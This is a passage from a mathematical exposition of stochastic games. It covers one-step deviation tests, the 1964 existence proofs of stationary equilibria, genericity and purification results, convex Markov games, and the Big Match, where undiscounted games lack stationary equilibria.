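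- The victim's payoff from continuing is −1 + 2β − β² + 2β³ − …, which equals (2β − 1)/(1 − β²). Defecting instead gives 0 now and 0 later, so the victim continues if β ≥ 1/2.
- The lone defector gets (2 − β)/(1 − β²) from continuing, which is more than the single payoff of 1 from cooperating.
- Once both defect forever, cooperating for one stage costs 1 and brings nothing.

So the pattern is an equilibrium exactly when β ≥ 1/2.

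### Stationary best replies

The test checks whether a given policy is a best reply. Results from the 1960s also show that a stationary best reply always exists in a finite game. Much of that theory is due to David Blackwell, whose paper "Discounted dynamic programming" appeared in 1965. The citation for his 1979 prize from the operations research society INFORMS, given on the society's page *David Blackwell*, credits his papers of 1961 to 1966 with giving dynamic programming a rigorous mathematical footing.

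For finitely many states and actions, the proof starts from the best-reply recursion, which is Shapley's equation for a single decision-maker and so has exactly one solution Wᵢ. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state defines a stationary policy. Because these actions attain the maximum, Wᵢ also satisfies the policy's evaluation recursion. That recursion has only one solution, so the policy's value is Wᵢ. Since Wᵢ satisfies the best-reply recursion, no one-step change improves on the policy, and by the test no history-dependent policy does either.

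When the other players use stationary policies, player i gains nothing from memory or randomising. In equilibrium, a player may still have to randomise, as in the game of sides, but only to keep the others from gaining by deviating.

This result also explains why two different definitions of stationary equilibrium select the same profiles. Levy rules out gains from any policy, including those that depend on the history. Levy and McLennan (2014), in their corrigendum to Levy's paper, mention only stationary deviations. The definitions are equivalent because a player who can gain by deviating at all can gain with a stationary policy.

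With uncountably many states, measurability becomes a problem even for a single decision-maker. An expected payoff is defined only if the values form a measurable function of the state, roughly one regular enough to average. Taking a maximum over actions can destroy this property. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives a known example in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. The player receives 1 if the pair (s, a) lies in a certain set B of the unit square, and 0 otherwise. The best payoff is therefore 1 in exactly those states where some action puts the pair in B. These states form the projection of B onto the state axis. B can be a Borel set, the standard kind in probability theory, even when its projection is not. The best payoff is then not a Borel function of the state, although the stage payoff is a Borel function of the state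 and action.

Light proves that two conditions prevent this difficulty. First, for some suitable class of functions, applying the right side of the best-reply recursion to any function in the class must give a function in the same class. Second, for every function in the class and every ε > 0, a single measurable rule for choosing actions must come within ε of the maximum in every state. Then the recursion has exactly one solution in the class, this solution gives the best attainable payoffs, and for every ε > 0 some stationary policy comes within ε of them from every state. With bounded payoffs and countably many states, the conditions always hold. With uncountably many states, they hold if, for example, the sets of actions are compact and the payoffs and transitions are continuous in suitable senses. They also hold much more generally if one allows a larger class of measurable functions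 than the Borel ones.

Discounting also affects which guarantees of near-optimality hold. For discounted problems, Blackwell obtained stationary policies that come within ε of the best payoff from all starting states, except perhaps a set with probability zero under a given starting distribution. His later paper, "Positive Dynamic Programming", deals with undiscounted totals of nonnegative payoffs. According to Peerzada's (2024) critique of that paper, also titled *Positive Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell established only a weaker form of near-optimality for such problems and gave an example in which the earlier guarantee fails.

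### Small one-step gains

Numerical methods rarely produce a profile that passes the test exactly. Suppose instead that changing one action never gains a player more than ε:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) + ε for every player, state and action.

Then no deviation of any length gains more than ε/(1 − β). To see this, let player i follow any policy while the others keep to π. Write uₜ for player i's payoff at stage t. After any history,

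E[uₜ + βVᵢ(sₜ₊₁) | history] ≤ Vᵢ(sₜ) + ε.

Discounting these inequalities and adding them up over the first n stages, as in Shapley's proof, gives

E[u₁ + βu₂ + … + βⁿ⁻¹uₙ] + βⁿ E[Vᵢ(sₙ₊₁)] ≤ Vᵢ(s₁) + ε(1 + β + … + βⁿ⁻¹).

As n grows, the left side approaches player i's payoff from the deviation, and the right side approaches Vᵢ(s₁) + ε/(1 − β). Levy states this bound and a converse. In an ε-equilibrium, no deviation gains more than ε, so no one-step deviation does either. So if the largest one-step gain is g, the largest total gain lies between g and g/(1 − β).

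In the earlier profile, where both players restrain with probability 0.7, restraining for certain just once is worth about 4.03 in Rich, compared with 3.86 from following the policy, so the one-step gain is 0.164. The bound on the total gain is five times as large, or 0.82. The actual total gain is 4.375 − 3.86, or about 0.51. It is smaller than the bound because the resource eventually runs out, and there is nothing to gain in Empty.

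The bound can't be improved in general. In a one-player game with a single state and two actions, with payoffs 0 and ε, a player who always chooses 0 gains ε by switching for one stage and ε/(1 − β) by switching permanently.

The factor 1/(1 − β) makes the approximate test less informative when players are patient. At β = 0.99, one-step gains must be below 0.01 to guarantee that nobody can gain more than 1 in total.

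### Where the test fails

The last part of the proof requires that payoffs in the distant future have little effect on the total. This fails when players care only about their long-run average payoff per stage, which depends entirely on the distant future. Consider a single player with one state and two actions, with payoffs 0 and 1. Always choosing 0 gives an average of 0. Switching to 1 for one stage, or for a million, leaves the average at 0, so the policy passes the test even though always choosing 1 gives an average of 1. The backward induction still works, but it does not rule out profitable deviations that never end.

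An example in NYU lecture notes shows the same gap. One player repeatedly chooses a or b and receives a total payoff of 1 if they choose a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b passes the one-step test because switching to a once still yields 0, but always choosing a yields 1.

When payoffs are long-run averages, a single deviation can change them only through a lasting effect on the state. In the shared-resource game, taking once against a restraining opponent lowers a player's expected long-run average from 2 to 1, because the resource is lost with probability one half. Without discounting, some games, such as the Big Match, have no stationary equilibrium.

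Discounting at a constant rate also matters because the proof assumes that a change which looks unprofitable to the player who reaches stage n also looked unprofitable at stage 1. People with present bias violate this assumption. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, someone prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Once the year has passed, that person will prefer the one apple.

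Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study the standard model of present-biased preferences. The player multiplies all future payoffs by an extra factor κ of at most 1, on top of ordinary discounting, so payoffs at successive stages have weights 1, κβ, κβ², and so on. The extra factor affects comparisons between the current stage and a later one, but not between two later stages. With κ = 0.4 and almost no ordinary discounting, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today, but κ scales down both options equally when the choice is between one apple in a year and two apples a day after that.

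Suppose this person can enrol in a course today for a payoff of −0.2, sit the exam tomorrow for a payoff of −2 and receive a payoff of 3 the day after. The policy is never to enrol and never to sit an exam. Enrolling today and skipping the exam tomorrow loses 0.2. For someone who has enrolled, sitting the exam is worth −2 + 0.4 × 3 = −0.8 on the day, so no single change improves on the policy. Seen from today, however, enrolling and then sitting the exam is worth −0.2 + 0.4 × (−2 + 3) = 0.2. The test misses this joint improvement because tomorrow's self disagrees with today's about the exam. Without the bias, sitting the exam would be worth 1 on the day, and the test would reject the policy.

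Abbring and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the person's successive selves, each of whom controls one action and correctly predicts what the later selves will do. A policy that passes the test is then only an equilibrium among the selves. Today's self may prefer another plan and would pay for a way to commit to it, for instance by locking savings away. Their model also includes random shocks to the payoffs of each choice. Such an equilibrium always exists in this model, and if the final date is fixed, it is unique except for ties.

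It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they have this bias. Abbring and colleagues show that choice data usually determine κ and β in principle, given suitable assumptions about which features of a situation affect current payoffs. But the two factors influence choices in nearly the same way, so realistic samples give a much more precise estimate of their product than of either factor alone.

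Finally, the recursions assume that the total payoff is a sum over stages, so a player can ignore past payoffs. Suppose a player acts twice in the same state and receives 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. A stationary policy that chooses the first action with probability x earns 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2. A player who remembers the first action can always earn 1. The state has no single continuation value because the best second action depends on the first. The one-step deviation test still works if it covers every history, as in Manea's version, or if the state also records the first action. Even the full history is not enough in convex Markov games, where payoffs may depend on the expected frequency of each state and action across all possible paths of play.

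## 1964: a stationary equilibrium in every finite discounted game

Shapley's contraction argument doesn't carry over to general games, because the equilibrium payoffs of an auxiliary game can jump, as they do in the shared-resource game. An existence proof therefore has to use the policies as well as the values.

*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) proves that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. Fink had in mind firms that compete for a market period after period. *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964), published next to Fink's paper in a Hiroshima University journal, allows infinitely many actions and acknowledges that its proof is closely related to Fink's.

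### Kakutani's theorem

The theorem was already known for one-stage games. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. He used Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem for maps that assign a set of points to each point.

Let K be a nonempty subset of Euclidean space that is compact (bounded and containing its boundary) and convex (containing the line segment between any two of its points). Let Φ assign to each point x of K a nonempty convex subset Φ(x) of K. Suppose Φ has a closed graph, meaning that if points xₖ in K converge to x, and points yₖ in Φ(xₖ) converge to y, then y is in Φ(x). By Kakutani's theorem, Φ then has a fixed point, which is a point x that belongs to Φ(x).

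For example, let K be the interval from 0 to 1, and let Φ(x) be {1} when x is below 1/2 and {0} when x is above 1/2. No point on either side of 1/2 is fixed. Because Φ has a closed graph, Φ(1/2) contains both 0 and 1. Because Φ(1/2) is convex, it also contains every point between them, including 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

Best replies in games behave in the same way. A player's best action switches abruptly at the point of indifference, but every mixture of the two actions is equally good there, so randomisation fills the gap between them.

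### The map on values and policies

In Takahashi's proof, each point of K is a pair (v, π). Here v is a guess about continuation values, with one number vᵢ(s) for each player i and state s, and π is a stationary policy profile. The guess v need not equal the values that π would produce.

Suppose that the others follow π today and that tomorrow's state will be worth what v predicts. If player i chooses aᵢ in state s, the expected payoff is

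Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + β Σ pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) vᵢ(s′),

where rᵢ and pᵢ are, as before, the stage payoffs and transition probabilities that player i faces when the others follow π. The map Φ sends (v, π) to every pair (w, ρ) that satisfies two conditions:

- wᵢ(s) is the maximum of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) over player i's actions;
- in each state, ρᵢ gives positive probability only to actions that attain this maximum.

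The updated list of values w is unique, but there may be many profiles ρ of one-step optimal policies. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) uses a version of the same map for two players who never move in the same state.

Kakutani's theorem applies if Φ meets its conditions.

**The domain is compact and convex.** Let M be the largest stage payoff in absolute value, and let B = M/(1 − β). We need only consider guesses between −B and B, because updating such a guess gives values of size at most M + βB = B. Policies are lists of probabilities. They form a closed and bounded set, and averaging two policies state by state gives another policy.

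The images are nonempty because, with finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum. They are convex because if two policies use only maximising actions, any mixture of them does too.

This step works because each player replies to the others' old policies in π. If Φ instead returned the equilibria of the auxiliary games, its images might not be convex. Suppose two players want to pick the same side. Both picking Left is an equilibrium, and so is both picking Right. A weighted average of the two, in which each player picks Left with probability 0.9, is not an equilibrium because each would rather pick Left for certain.

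**The graph is closed.** Suppose pairs (vₖ, πₖ) converge to (v, π), and pairs (wₖ, ρₖ) in Φ(vₖ, πₖ) converge to (w, ρ). For every k, player i's mixed action in state s under ρₖ does at least as well as any other action, given vₖ and πₖ. The payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and values, so they are continuous and the inequality holds in the limit. Hence ρ is one-step optimal given v and π. By the same continuity, w is the correct update, so (w, ρ) is in Φ(v, π).

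Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a pair (v, π) that belongs to its own image.

### Why a fixed point is an equilibrium

At a fixed point, vᵢ(s) is the highest payoff that any single action gives player i in state s, and πᵢ uses only actions that give this payoff. The average payoff under πᵢ is therefore also vᵢ(s), so v satisfies the evaluation recursion for π. That recursion has only one solution, so the guessed values v are the continuation values that π produces. Since no action gives more than vᵢ(s), the profile π passes the one-step deviation test and is a stationary equilibrium.

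Conversely, every stationary equilibrium, paired with its continuation values, is a fixed point of Φ, because no action improves on those values and the equilibrium policies attain them. The fixed points of Φ are therefore exactly the stationary equilibria, each paired with its values.

Fink's proof uses a map whose domain contains policy profiles but not values. When the other players' policies are fixed, player i's best-reply recursion is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution Wᵢ. Fink shows that these solutions change continuously with the policies. The map sends each profile π to the set of all profiles of stationary best replies to π, and Kakutani's theorem applies to it. In general games, Shapley's contraction argument therefore still works for each player's own problem, and only the interaction between players needs Kakutani's theorem.

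Fink lets each player have a separate discount factor. The proof also works when players can choose only from a closed convex set of policies, for example if each player must play every action with probability at least 1%.

Neither proof provides a way to find the equilibrium. Applying the map repeatedly can produce a cycle even when the equilibrium is unique, as in the game of sides. Suppose both players start with Left, and each then replies to the other's last choice. Player 2, who wants a mismatch, switches to Right. Player 1 follows, player 2 returns to Left, and player 1 follows again, so both are back at Left and the cycle repeats.

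### Three equilibria in the shared-resource game

Besides mutual restraint and mutual taking, the shared-resource game has a mixed equilibrium at β = 0.8.

Suppose player 2 restrains with probability q, and player 1 expects Rich to be worth V tomorrow. Player 1's payoffs are

- 2q + 0.4(1 + q)V from restraining;
- 1 + 2q + 0.4qV from taking.

The difference is 0.4V − 1 whatever q is, so player 1 is willing to randomise only if V = 2.5. Both actions then give 1 + 3q. This must also equal 2.5, because the value of Rich is the same today as tomorrow, so q = 1/2. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must also restrain with probability 1/2.

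| Probability that each player restrains | Value of Rich | Payoff from restraining once | Payoff from taking once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

There are no other stationary equilibria. If either player randomises, both must choose each action with probability 1/2. If neither randomises, only mutual restraint and mutual taking pass the one-step deviation test.

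A contraction has only one fixed point, so neither Φ nor any other map whose fixed points correspond to the stationary equilibria of this game can be a contraction under any metric.

The result of repeated updating now depends on the initial guess. If the initial guess is q = 1/2 and V = 2.51, the updated value is 2.506 and restraint is optimal. The next values are about 4.00 and 5.20, and they keep rising towards 10. If V starts at 2.49 instead, the updated value is 2.498, but taking is optimal, and the value is 1 from the next round on. The first guess leads to the equilibrium with restraint and the second to the one with taking, and neither leads to the mixed equilibrium between them.

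For a general discount factor β, players are indifferent when Rich is worth 2/β, and in the mixed equilibrium they restrain with probability (2 − β)/(3β). This probability falls from 1 at β = 1/2 towards 1/3 as β approaches 1, so more patient players restrain less. Each player's probability has to keep the other player indifferent. A patient player has strong reasons to protect the resource, so the opponent has to make it less valuable by restraining less. Few people would predict this from watching real fisheries, which is a reason to be cautious about using mixed equilibria as forecasts.

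### Infinitely many actions or states

Takahashi's theorem covers games in which players choose from a continuum, such as prices between 0 and 100. The number of states is still finite. In each state, every player's action set must be compact, and the payoffs and transition probabilities must be continuous in the joint action. Like Shapley, Takahashi uses stopping probabilities with a positive lower bound in place of a discount factor.

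Probability distributions over infinitely many actions form an infinite-dimensional set, so Kakutani's original theorem no longer applies. Takahashi uses an extension that Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published separately in 1952. The rest of the proof is nearly the same. Compactness and continuity ensure that a best action exists and the graph is closed. Without them, even a single player may have no best choice. For example, a player who can name any number below 1 and receive it as a payoff can always do better by naming a slightly larger one.

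Fink suggests that the same techniques yield "ε-effective strategies" for arbitrary sets of actions. This holds for one player's replies to fixed policies, but not for equilibria in general. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the lower number pays 1 to the other. Against any policy, naming a large enough number wins almost 1 on average. The payoffs sum to zero, so at least one player gets at most 0 and could gain almost 1 by switching. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

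Fink's closing remarks also extend the theorem to countably many states, provided that each player still has finitely many actions in each state and a single bound applies to all stage payoffs. A policy is now an infinite list of probability distributions, and a sequence of policies converges if it converges in every state. The set of policies is still compact in this sense. Any sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges in the first state, which has a further subsequence that converges in the second state, and so on. Taking the first policy from the first subsequence, the second policy from the second subsequence, and so on gives a subsequence that converges in every state.

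Expected continuation values remain continuous because, after any joint action, all but a tiny part of the probability falls on finitely many next states. The values converge in those states, and the common bound on values keeps the contribution of the other states small.

Federgruen's 1978 paper, *On N-person stochastic games by denumerable state space*, combined the two extensions by allowing countably many states and compact action sets. It gave the first proof of that case, according to He and Sun. Vrieze's *The stochastic non-cooperative countable-person game with countable state space* also allows countably many players, under continuity assumptions on payoffs and transitions. The approach fails with uncountably many states, where the lack of convexity in the equilibrium payoffs of the auxiliary games becomes an obstacle.

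### How many equilibria there are

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't limit how many there are. If all payoffs are zero, for example, every profile is an equilibrium. In *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games*, Haller and Lagunoff (1999) proved that if the players, states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factors are held fixed, the game has only finitely many stationary equilibria for almost all stage payoffs. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible payoffs, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area.

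The proof begins with equilibria in which every player uses every action with positive probability. If a player has m actions in some state, the policy has m − 1 free probabilities there, since they must add up to 1. Requiring all m actions to be equally good gives m − 1 equations, so there are as many equations as unknowns across all players and states. Haller and Lagunoff show that, for almost all payoffs, the solutions are isolated points. The set of equilibria is compact, so if all its points are isolated, there are only finitely many. If an equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the same argument applies to the smaller game without them, and there are only finitely many smaller games.

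The equations are harder to handle than in a one-shot game, where a player's payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. In a stochastic game, changing a policy also changes how often each state occurs, so the payoff is a ratio of polynomials. Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, avoid much of this difficulty by writing the equations in terms of one-step deviations.

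The main observation is that, once the policies to be played from tomorrow on are fixed, the stage payoffs and the tables of the auxiliary games determine each other. Averaging the entries in each state's table, using the probabilities in the policies, gives that state's value. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each entry then leaves the stage payoff. Any collection of tables therefore comes from some choice of stage payoffs, so methods for studying typical one-shot games also work for stochastic games.

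Doraszelski and Escobar call an equilibrium regular if the system of equations that defines it has a derivative matrix of full rank there. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, every stationary equilibrium is regular. A regular equilibrium is isolated, and it changes smoothly, without disappearing or splitting, when the payoffs, transition probabilities or discount factors change slightly. This matters because economists estimate these quantities from data, with some error.

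Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, add that the number of stationary equilibria is almost always odd. They connect the game to an artificial problem in which each player has fixed beliefs about the others and only one best response. As the others' actual policies gradually replace these beliefs, the solutions trace out curves. One curve leads from the artificial problem's single solution to an equilibrium of the game. Any other curve that reaches an equilibrium turns back and ends at a second one, so the remaining equilibria come in pairs.

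The shared-resource game shows both the rule and an exception. It has three stationary equilibria when β is above 1/2 and one when β is below 1/2. At β = 1/2, the mixed equilibrium coincides with mutual restraint, which leaves two. Mutual restraint is then not regular, because taking is equally good but no player does it. If the payoff from mutual restraint rises slightly above 2, the mixed equilibrium separates from mutual restraint, giving three equilibria again. If it falls slightly below 2, only mutual taking remains.

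A result about almost all games may not cover the games that people want to study. In some models of price competition, two firms take turns changing their prices, and a given pair of prices yields the same profits whichever firm moved last. Many payoffs are therefore equal by construction, so these games have zero volume among games with unrestricted payoffs. Haller and Lagunoff point out that their theorem doesn't cover such alternating-move games, which they treat in a separate paper.

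### Private shocks in models of industries

The best-known economic application is Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes's 1995 model, in which firms invest, enter a market and leave it. Doraszelski and Escobar study a small version with two firms whose only decision is whether to leave. In an example that fits their assumptions, the firms earn nothing while both are in the market, and a firm alone in the market earns 2 per stage. A firm that leaves receives a one-time scrap value of 5, and the discount factor is 0.8.

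A monopoly that starts at the next stage is worth 0.8 × 2/(1 − 0.8) = 8 today. That is more than the scrap value, so each firm wants the other to leave first. In two of the equilibria, one firm leaves at once and the other stays. In the third, each firm leaves with probability 1/4 at every stage. Staying is then worth 0.8 × (1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 5) = 5, the same as leaving.

The third equilibrium is the only one in which identical firms use the same strategy, but why should an indifferent firm leave with probability 1/4 rather than some other probability? John Harsanyi gave an answer for one-shot games in 1973. Suppose each firm's payoffs are affected by small shocks that only that firm can see. The firm then almost always has a single best action, but its rival can't predict which one.

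Suppose that at every stage each firm's scrap value is 5 plus a new private shock, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm leaves if its scrap value exceeds about 5.43, which happens with probability 0.284. If the shocks lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the cutoff is about 5.05 and the probability is 0.254. As the shocks shrink to zero, the probability approaches 1/4, and each firm's uncertainty about its rival approaches that in the mixed equilibrium without either firm randomizing.

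Doraszelski and Escobar prove this kind of result, called purification, for stochastic games in general. Every regular stationary equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with ever smaller private shocks, in which players almost never have to randomise. Almost all games have only regular equilibria, so in almost all games every stationary equilibrium can be purified. Conversely, any limit of equilibria of the games with shocks, as the shocks vanish, is an equilibrium of the original game. This complements the argument of Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, who used private shocks to eliminate equilibria that depend on irrelevant parts of the past.

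The shocks also simplify the existence proof. If they have a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so the values and the others' choice probabilities determine a player's own choice probabilities uniquely and continuously. The map then returns a single point instead of a set, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point, can replace Kakutani's.

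Private shocks are now standard in applied work, partly because they often make games easier to solve numerically and to fit to data. Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, uses them in a model where firms get opportunities to act at random moments. Blevins shows that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists even when the rate of these opportunities differs between firms and between states. Because no two firms move at the same time, there tend to be fewer equilibria, although there can still be more than one.

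### Payoffs that depend on the whole pattern of visits

All these results assume that a player's total payoff is a discounted sum. Convex Markov games, which Ian Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2025, drop this assumption. Player i's payoff may depend on the discounted frequency of each state and action,

λᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − β) Σ βᵗ⁻¹ Pr(sₜ = s and player i chooses aᵢ at stage t),

where the sum runs over all stages. An ordinary discounted payoff is linear in these frequencies when the others' policies are fixed. In a convex Markov game, the payoff can be any continuous function that is concave in them. (A concave function never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph.) For example, a player may want to visit all states about equally often, or to reproduce the pattern of visits of an expert.

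Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, explain that the 1964 proof fails here because there is no recursion for the values and a player's best replies need not form a convex set of policies. A one-player example shows the failure of convexity. The player starts in state First and can continue to Second or quit. From Second, the player can continue to Goal or quit. Goal and the state that follows quitting are both permanent. Let x and y be the probabilities of continuing in First and Second. With β = 0.8, the discounted frequency of Goal is 0.64xy. Suppose the player wants this frequency to be 0.32 and loses the square of any difference.

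A policy is then optimal if xy = 1/2. Continuing for certain in First and with probability 1/2 in Second is optimal, and so is the reverse. But the average of these two policies has x = y = 3/4, so xy = 9/16, which is too high to be optimal. The set of optimal policies, which is a curve, is therefore not convex. Gemp and colleagues proved existence with a theorem of Gérard Debreu's that allows nonconvex sets of best replies if they can be shrunk continuously to a point, as this curve can.

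Barakat and colleagues give a simpler proof, which also allows payoffs to depend on the other players' frequencies. They assume that payoffs are differentiable and jointly concave in all the frequencies, and that every state has positive probability at the start. They define a map in which each player shifts their policy slightly in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, then moves to the nearest valid policy if the shift leaves the allowed set. This map is continuous and returns a single profile, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point.

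At the fixed point, no player can gain from a small change of policy. Payoffs aren't concave in the policies, so a large change might still help. Barakat and colleagues rule this out with an inequality called gradient domination. The gain from any change of policy is at most a constant C times the largest first-order gain, which is calculated from the slope of the payoff at the current policy. If the largest first-order gain is zero, no change of policy helps. C depends on how much more often play reaches some state under a best reply than under the current policy. It is finite because play has a positive probability of starting in each state.

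For ordinary stochastic games, this is a new proof of Fink's theorem. The fixed point is an equilibrium for one distribution of starting states, which gives every state positive probability. Each player has a stationary best reply that is optimal from every state, so any policy that is optimal on average under this distribution must also be optimal from every state.

Barakat and colleagues state that convex Markov games also have an equilibrium that holds from every starting state and is therefore Markov perfect. They argue that the equilibria are the same for all starting distributions that give every state positive probability. This doesn't seem to be true in general, and the one-player example contradicts the conclusion. If play starts in Second, the frequency of Goal is 0.8y, so the player should continue with probability y = 0.4. But if play starts in First, y = 0.4 keeps the frequency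 of Goal at or below 0.256, while other policies reach exactly 0.32. No stationary policy is therefore optimal from both states. For convex Markov games, the Brouwer proof establishes only that a stationary Nash equilibrium exists for a given starting distribution.

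## Without discounting: where stationary equilibria fail, 1957 to 2026

The existence theorems of 1964 apply only when players discount the future. If players care only about their average payoff per stage over a very long time, a finite game may have no stationary equilibrium, even with two players, opposite interests and only one state in which anyone has a decision to make. The standard example is a game Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, now known as the Big Match.

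### The Big Match

At each stage, player 2 secretly picks Left or Right, and player 1 either continues or stops. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks Left | Player 2 picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 now and at every later stage | 0 now and at every later stage |
| Player 1 continues | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |

While player 1 continues, they earn a point each time player 2 picks Right. Player 1 wants to stop at a stage when player 2 picks Left, but can stop only once.

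Consider the discounted game first, with payoffs multiplied by 1 − β so that they are comparable with averages. If v is the value of the live state, the auxiliary game is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | βv | 1 − β + βv |

If player 1 stops with probability p, the expected payoff is p + (1 − p)βv against Left and (1 − p)(1 − β + βv) against Right. These are equal when p = (1 − p)(1 − β), so

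p = (1 − β)/(2 − β).

Substituting this back gives v = 1/2 for every discount factor β. Player 1 stops with probability 1/11 at each stage when β = 0.9 and 1/101 when β = 0.99.

As β approaches 1, p approaches 0, so these optimal policies converge to never stopping. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can always pick Left, and player 1 then gets nothing.

Keeping p small but positive doesn't help either. Suppose player 1 stops with probability 1/101 at each stage and player 2 always picks Right. Player 1 earns 100 points on average before stopping, then gets 0 forever. At β = 0.99, the discounted value of those points is half the largest possible discounted total. Over a million stages, they average 0.0001 per stage. Therefore, no stationary policy guarantees player 1 a long-run average above 0.

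The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium. Let y be the probability that player 2 picks Left. The long-run average is y if p is positive and 1 − y if p is 0. If p is positive, player 2's best reply is to always pick Right, but then player 1 would rather never stop. If p is 0, player 2's best reply is to always pick Left, but then player 1 would rather stop. The same comparison rules out stationary ε-equilibria for every ε below 1/3.

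The fixed-point proofs fail here because payoffs no longer vary continuously with policies. Against an opponent who always picks Right, player 1's average payoff is 1 if p = 0 and 0 for any p > 0. With discounting, a tiny p would change the payoff only slightly.

### Knowing the stage number is not enough

If the length of the game is known, Player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 1/2 by stopping with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2018) note in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*. This is a Markov policy, since it uses only the state and the stage number.

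When the length is unknown, no Markov policy guarantees more than 0. Such a policy fixes in advance the probability that player 1 stops at each stage, so player 2 can calculate a stage N after which player 1 has less than a 1% chance of ever stopping. Player 2 picks Right up to stage N and Left from then on. If player 1 stops by stage N, the payoff is 0 forever. If not, player 1 will almost certainly continue at every later stage, which also pays 0 against Left. The points from the first N stages make no difference in a long enough game.

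This reply works because player 2 changes behaviour. If player 2 had to use a stationary policy, player 1 could toss a coin once, stop immediately on heads and never stop on tails, and average y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2. But this result is specific to the example. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) gives player 2 one more action and finds that player 1 then has no Markov policy that is close to optimal for all sufficiently patient players.

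### A policy that keeps score

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 by responding to player 2's past choices. In the version that Renault presents, player 1 keeps a score k, which starts at a whole number M. The score rises by 1 when player 2 picks Right and falls by 1 when player 2 picks Left. At each stage, player 1 stops with probability 1/(k + 1)².

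After many Lefts, the score is low and player 1 is likely to stop, which is the right response to someone who keeps picking Left. After many Rights, player 1 is earning points and rarely risks stopping.

To find out what the policy guarantees, count the live state as worth 1/2, a permanent payoff of 1 as worth 1, and a permanent payoff of 0 as worth 0. The claim is that, from a score of k, the expected worth at any later stage is at least k/(2(k + 1)). With no stages to go, the live state is worth 1/2, which is more than the bound. Now suppose that the claim holds with one stage fewer to go, and let q = 1/(k + 1)² be the probability of stopping. For k ≥ 1, the expected worth is at least

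- q + (1 − q)(k − 1)/(2k) if player 2 picks Left;
- (1 − q)(k + 1)/(2(k + 2)) if player 2 picks Right.

Both expressions simplify to k/(2(k + 1)), so the bound holds whatever player 2 does. When k = 0, the bound is 0 and holds trivially.

The actual points keep pace with this notional worth. At a score of 0 player 1 stops for certain, so while play is live, player 2 can have picked Left at most M times more often than Right. Player 1 has therefore earned at least half a point per stage, minus M/2 in total. The average payoff over the first n stages is then at least

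M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

With M = 99, player 1 averages at least 0.49 in every game of 9,900 stages or more, without knowing how long the game will last.

Player 2's task is much easier, since tossing a coin at every stage holds player 1's expected payoff at each stage to exactly 1/2. A zero-sum game has uniform value v if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single policy that secures v to within ε in every sufficiently long game. The Big Match therefore has a uniform value of 1/2.

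Player 1 can't use the same strategy to secure exactly 1/2 in games of every length, because that requires stopping at the first stage with probability 1/2 in a one-stage game and 1/3 in a two-stage game.

The past matters even though it has no effect on the live state. The score doesn't change what player 1 could achieve from now on, but it determines how much risk player 1 can take now while keeping the guarantee for the whole game. Hansen and colleagues point out that the usual advice to ignore sunk costs seems to imply, wrongly, that a Markov policy does as well as any other.

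Hansen and colleagues prove that player 1 needs only one bit of memory, rather than the whole score, if player 1 also knows the stage number. Their policy divides time into blocks whose length grows slowly. Player 1 begins each block alert, and while alert stops with a small probability that increases through the block. After each Right, player 1 may, with small probability, switch from alert to continuing until the next block.

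One bit of memory is not enough for player 1 in the Big Match if player 2 can see it. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that no finite number of visible memory states guarantees player 1 more than 0. But in every finite zero-sum stochastic game, near-optimal play is possible with visible memory if the number of states grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of stages.

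The guarantee also depends on averaging from the first stage. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) studies a wider family of averages, which don't change when a stream of payoffs is shifted by one stage. Some of these averages put all their weight on long blocks of stages that begin later and later. Whatever policy player 1 uses, player 2 has a policy that brings player 1's payoff as close to 0 as desired under some such average.

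### A uniform value for every zero-sum game

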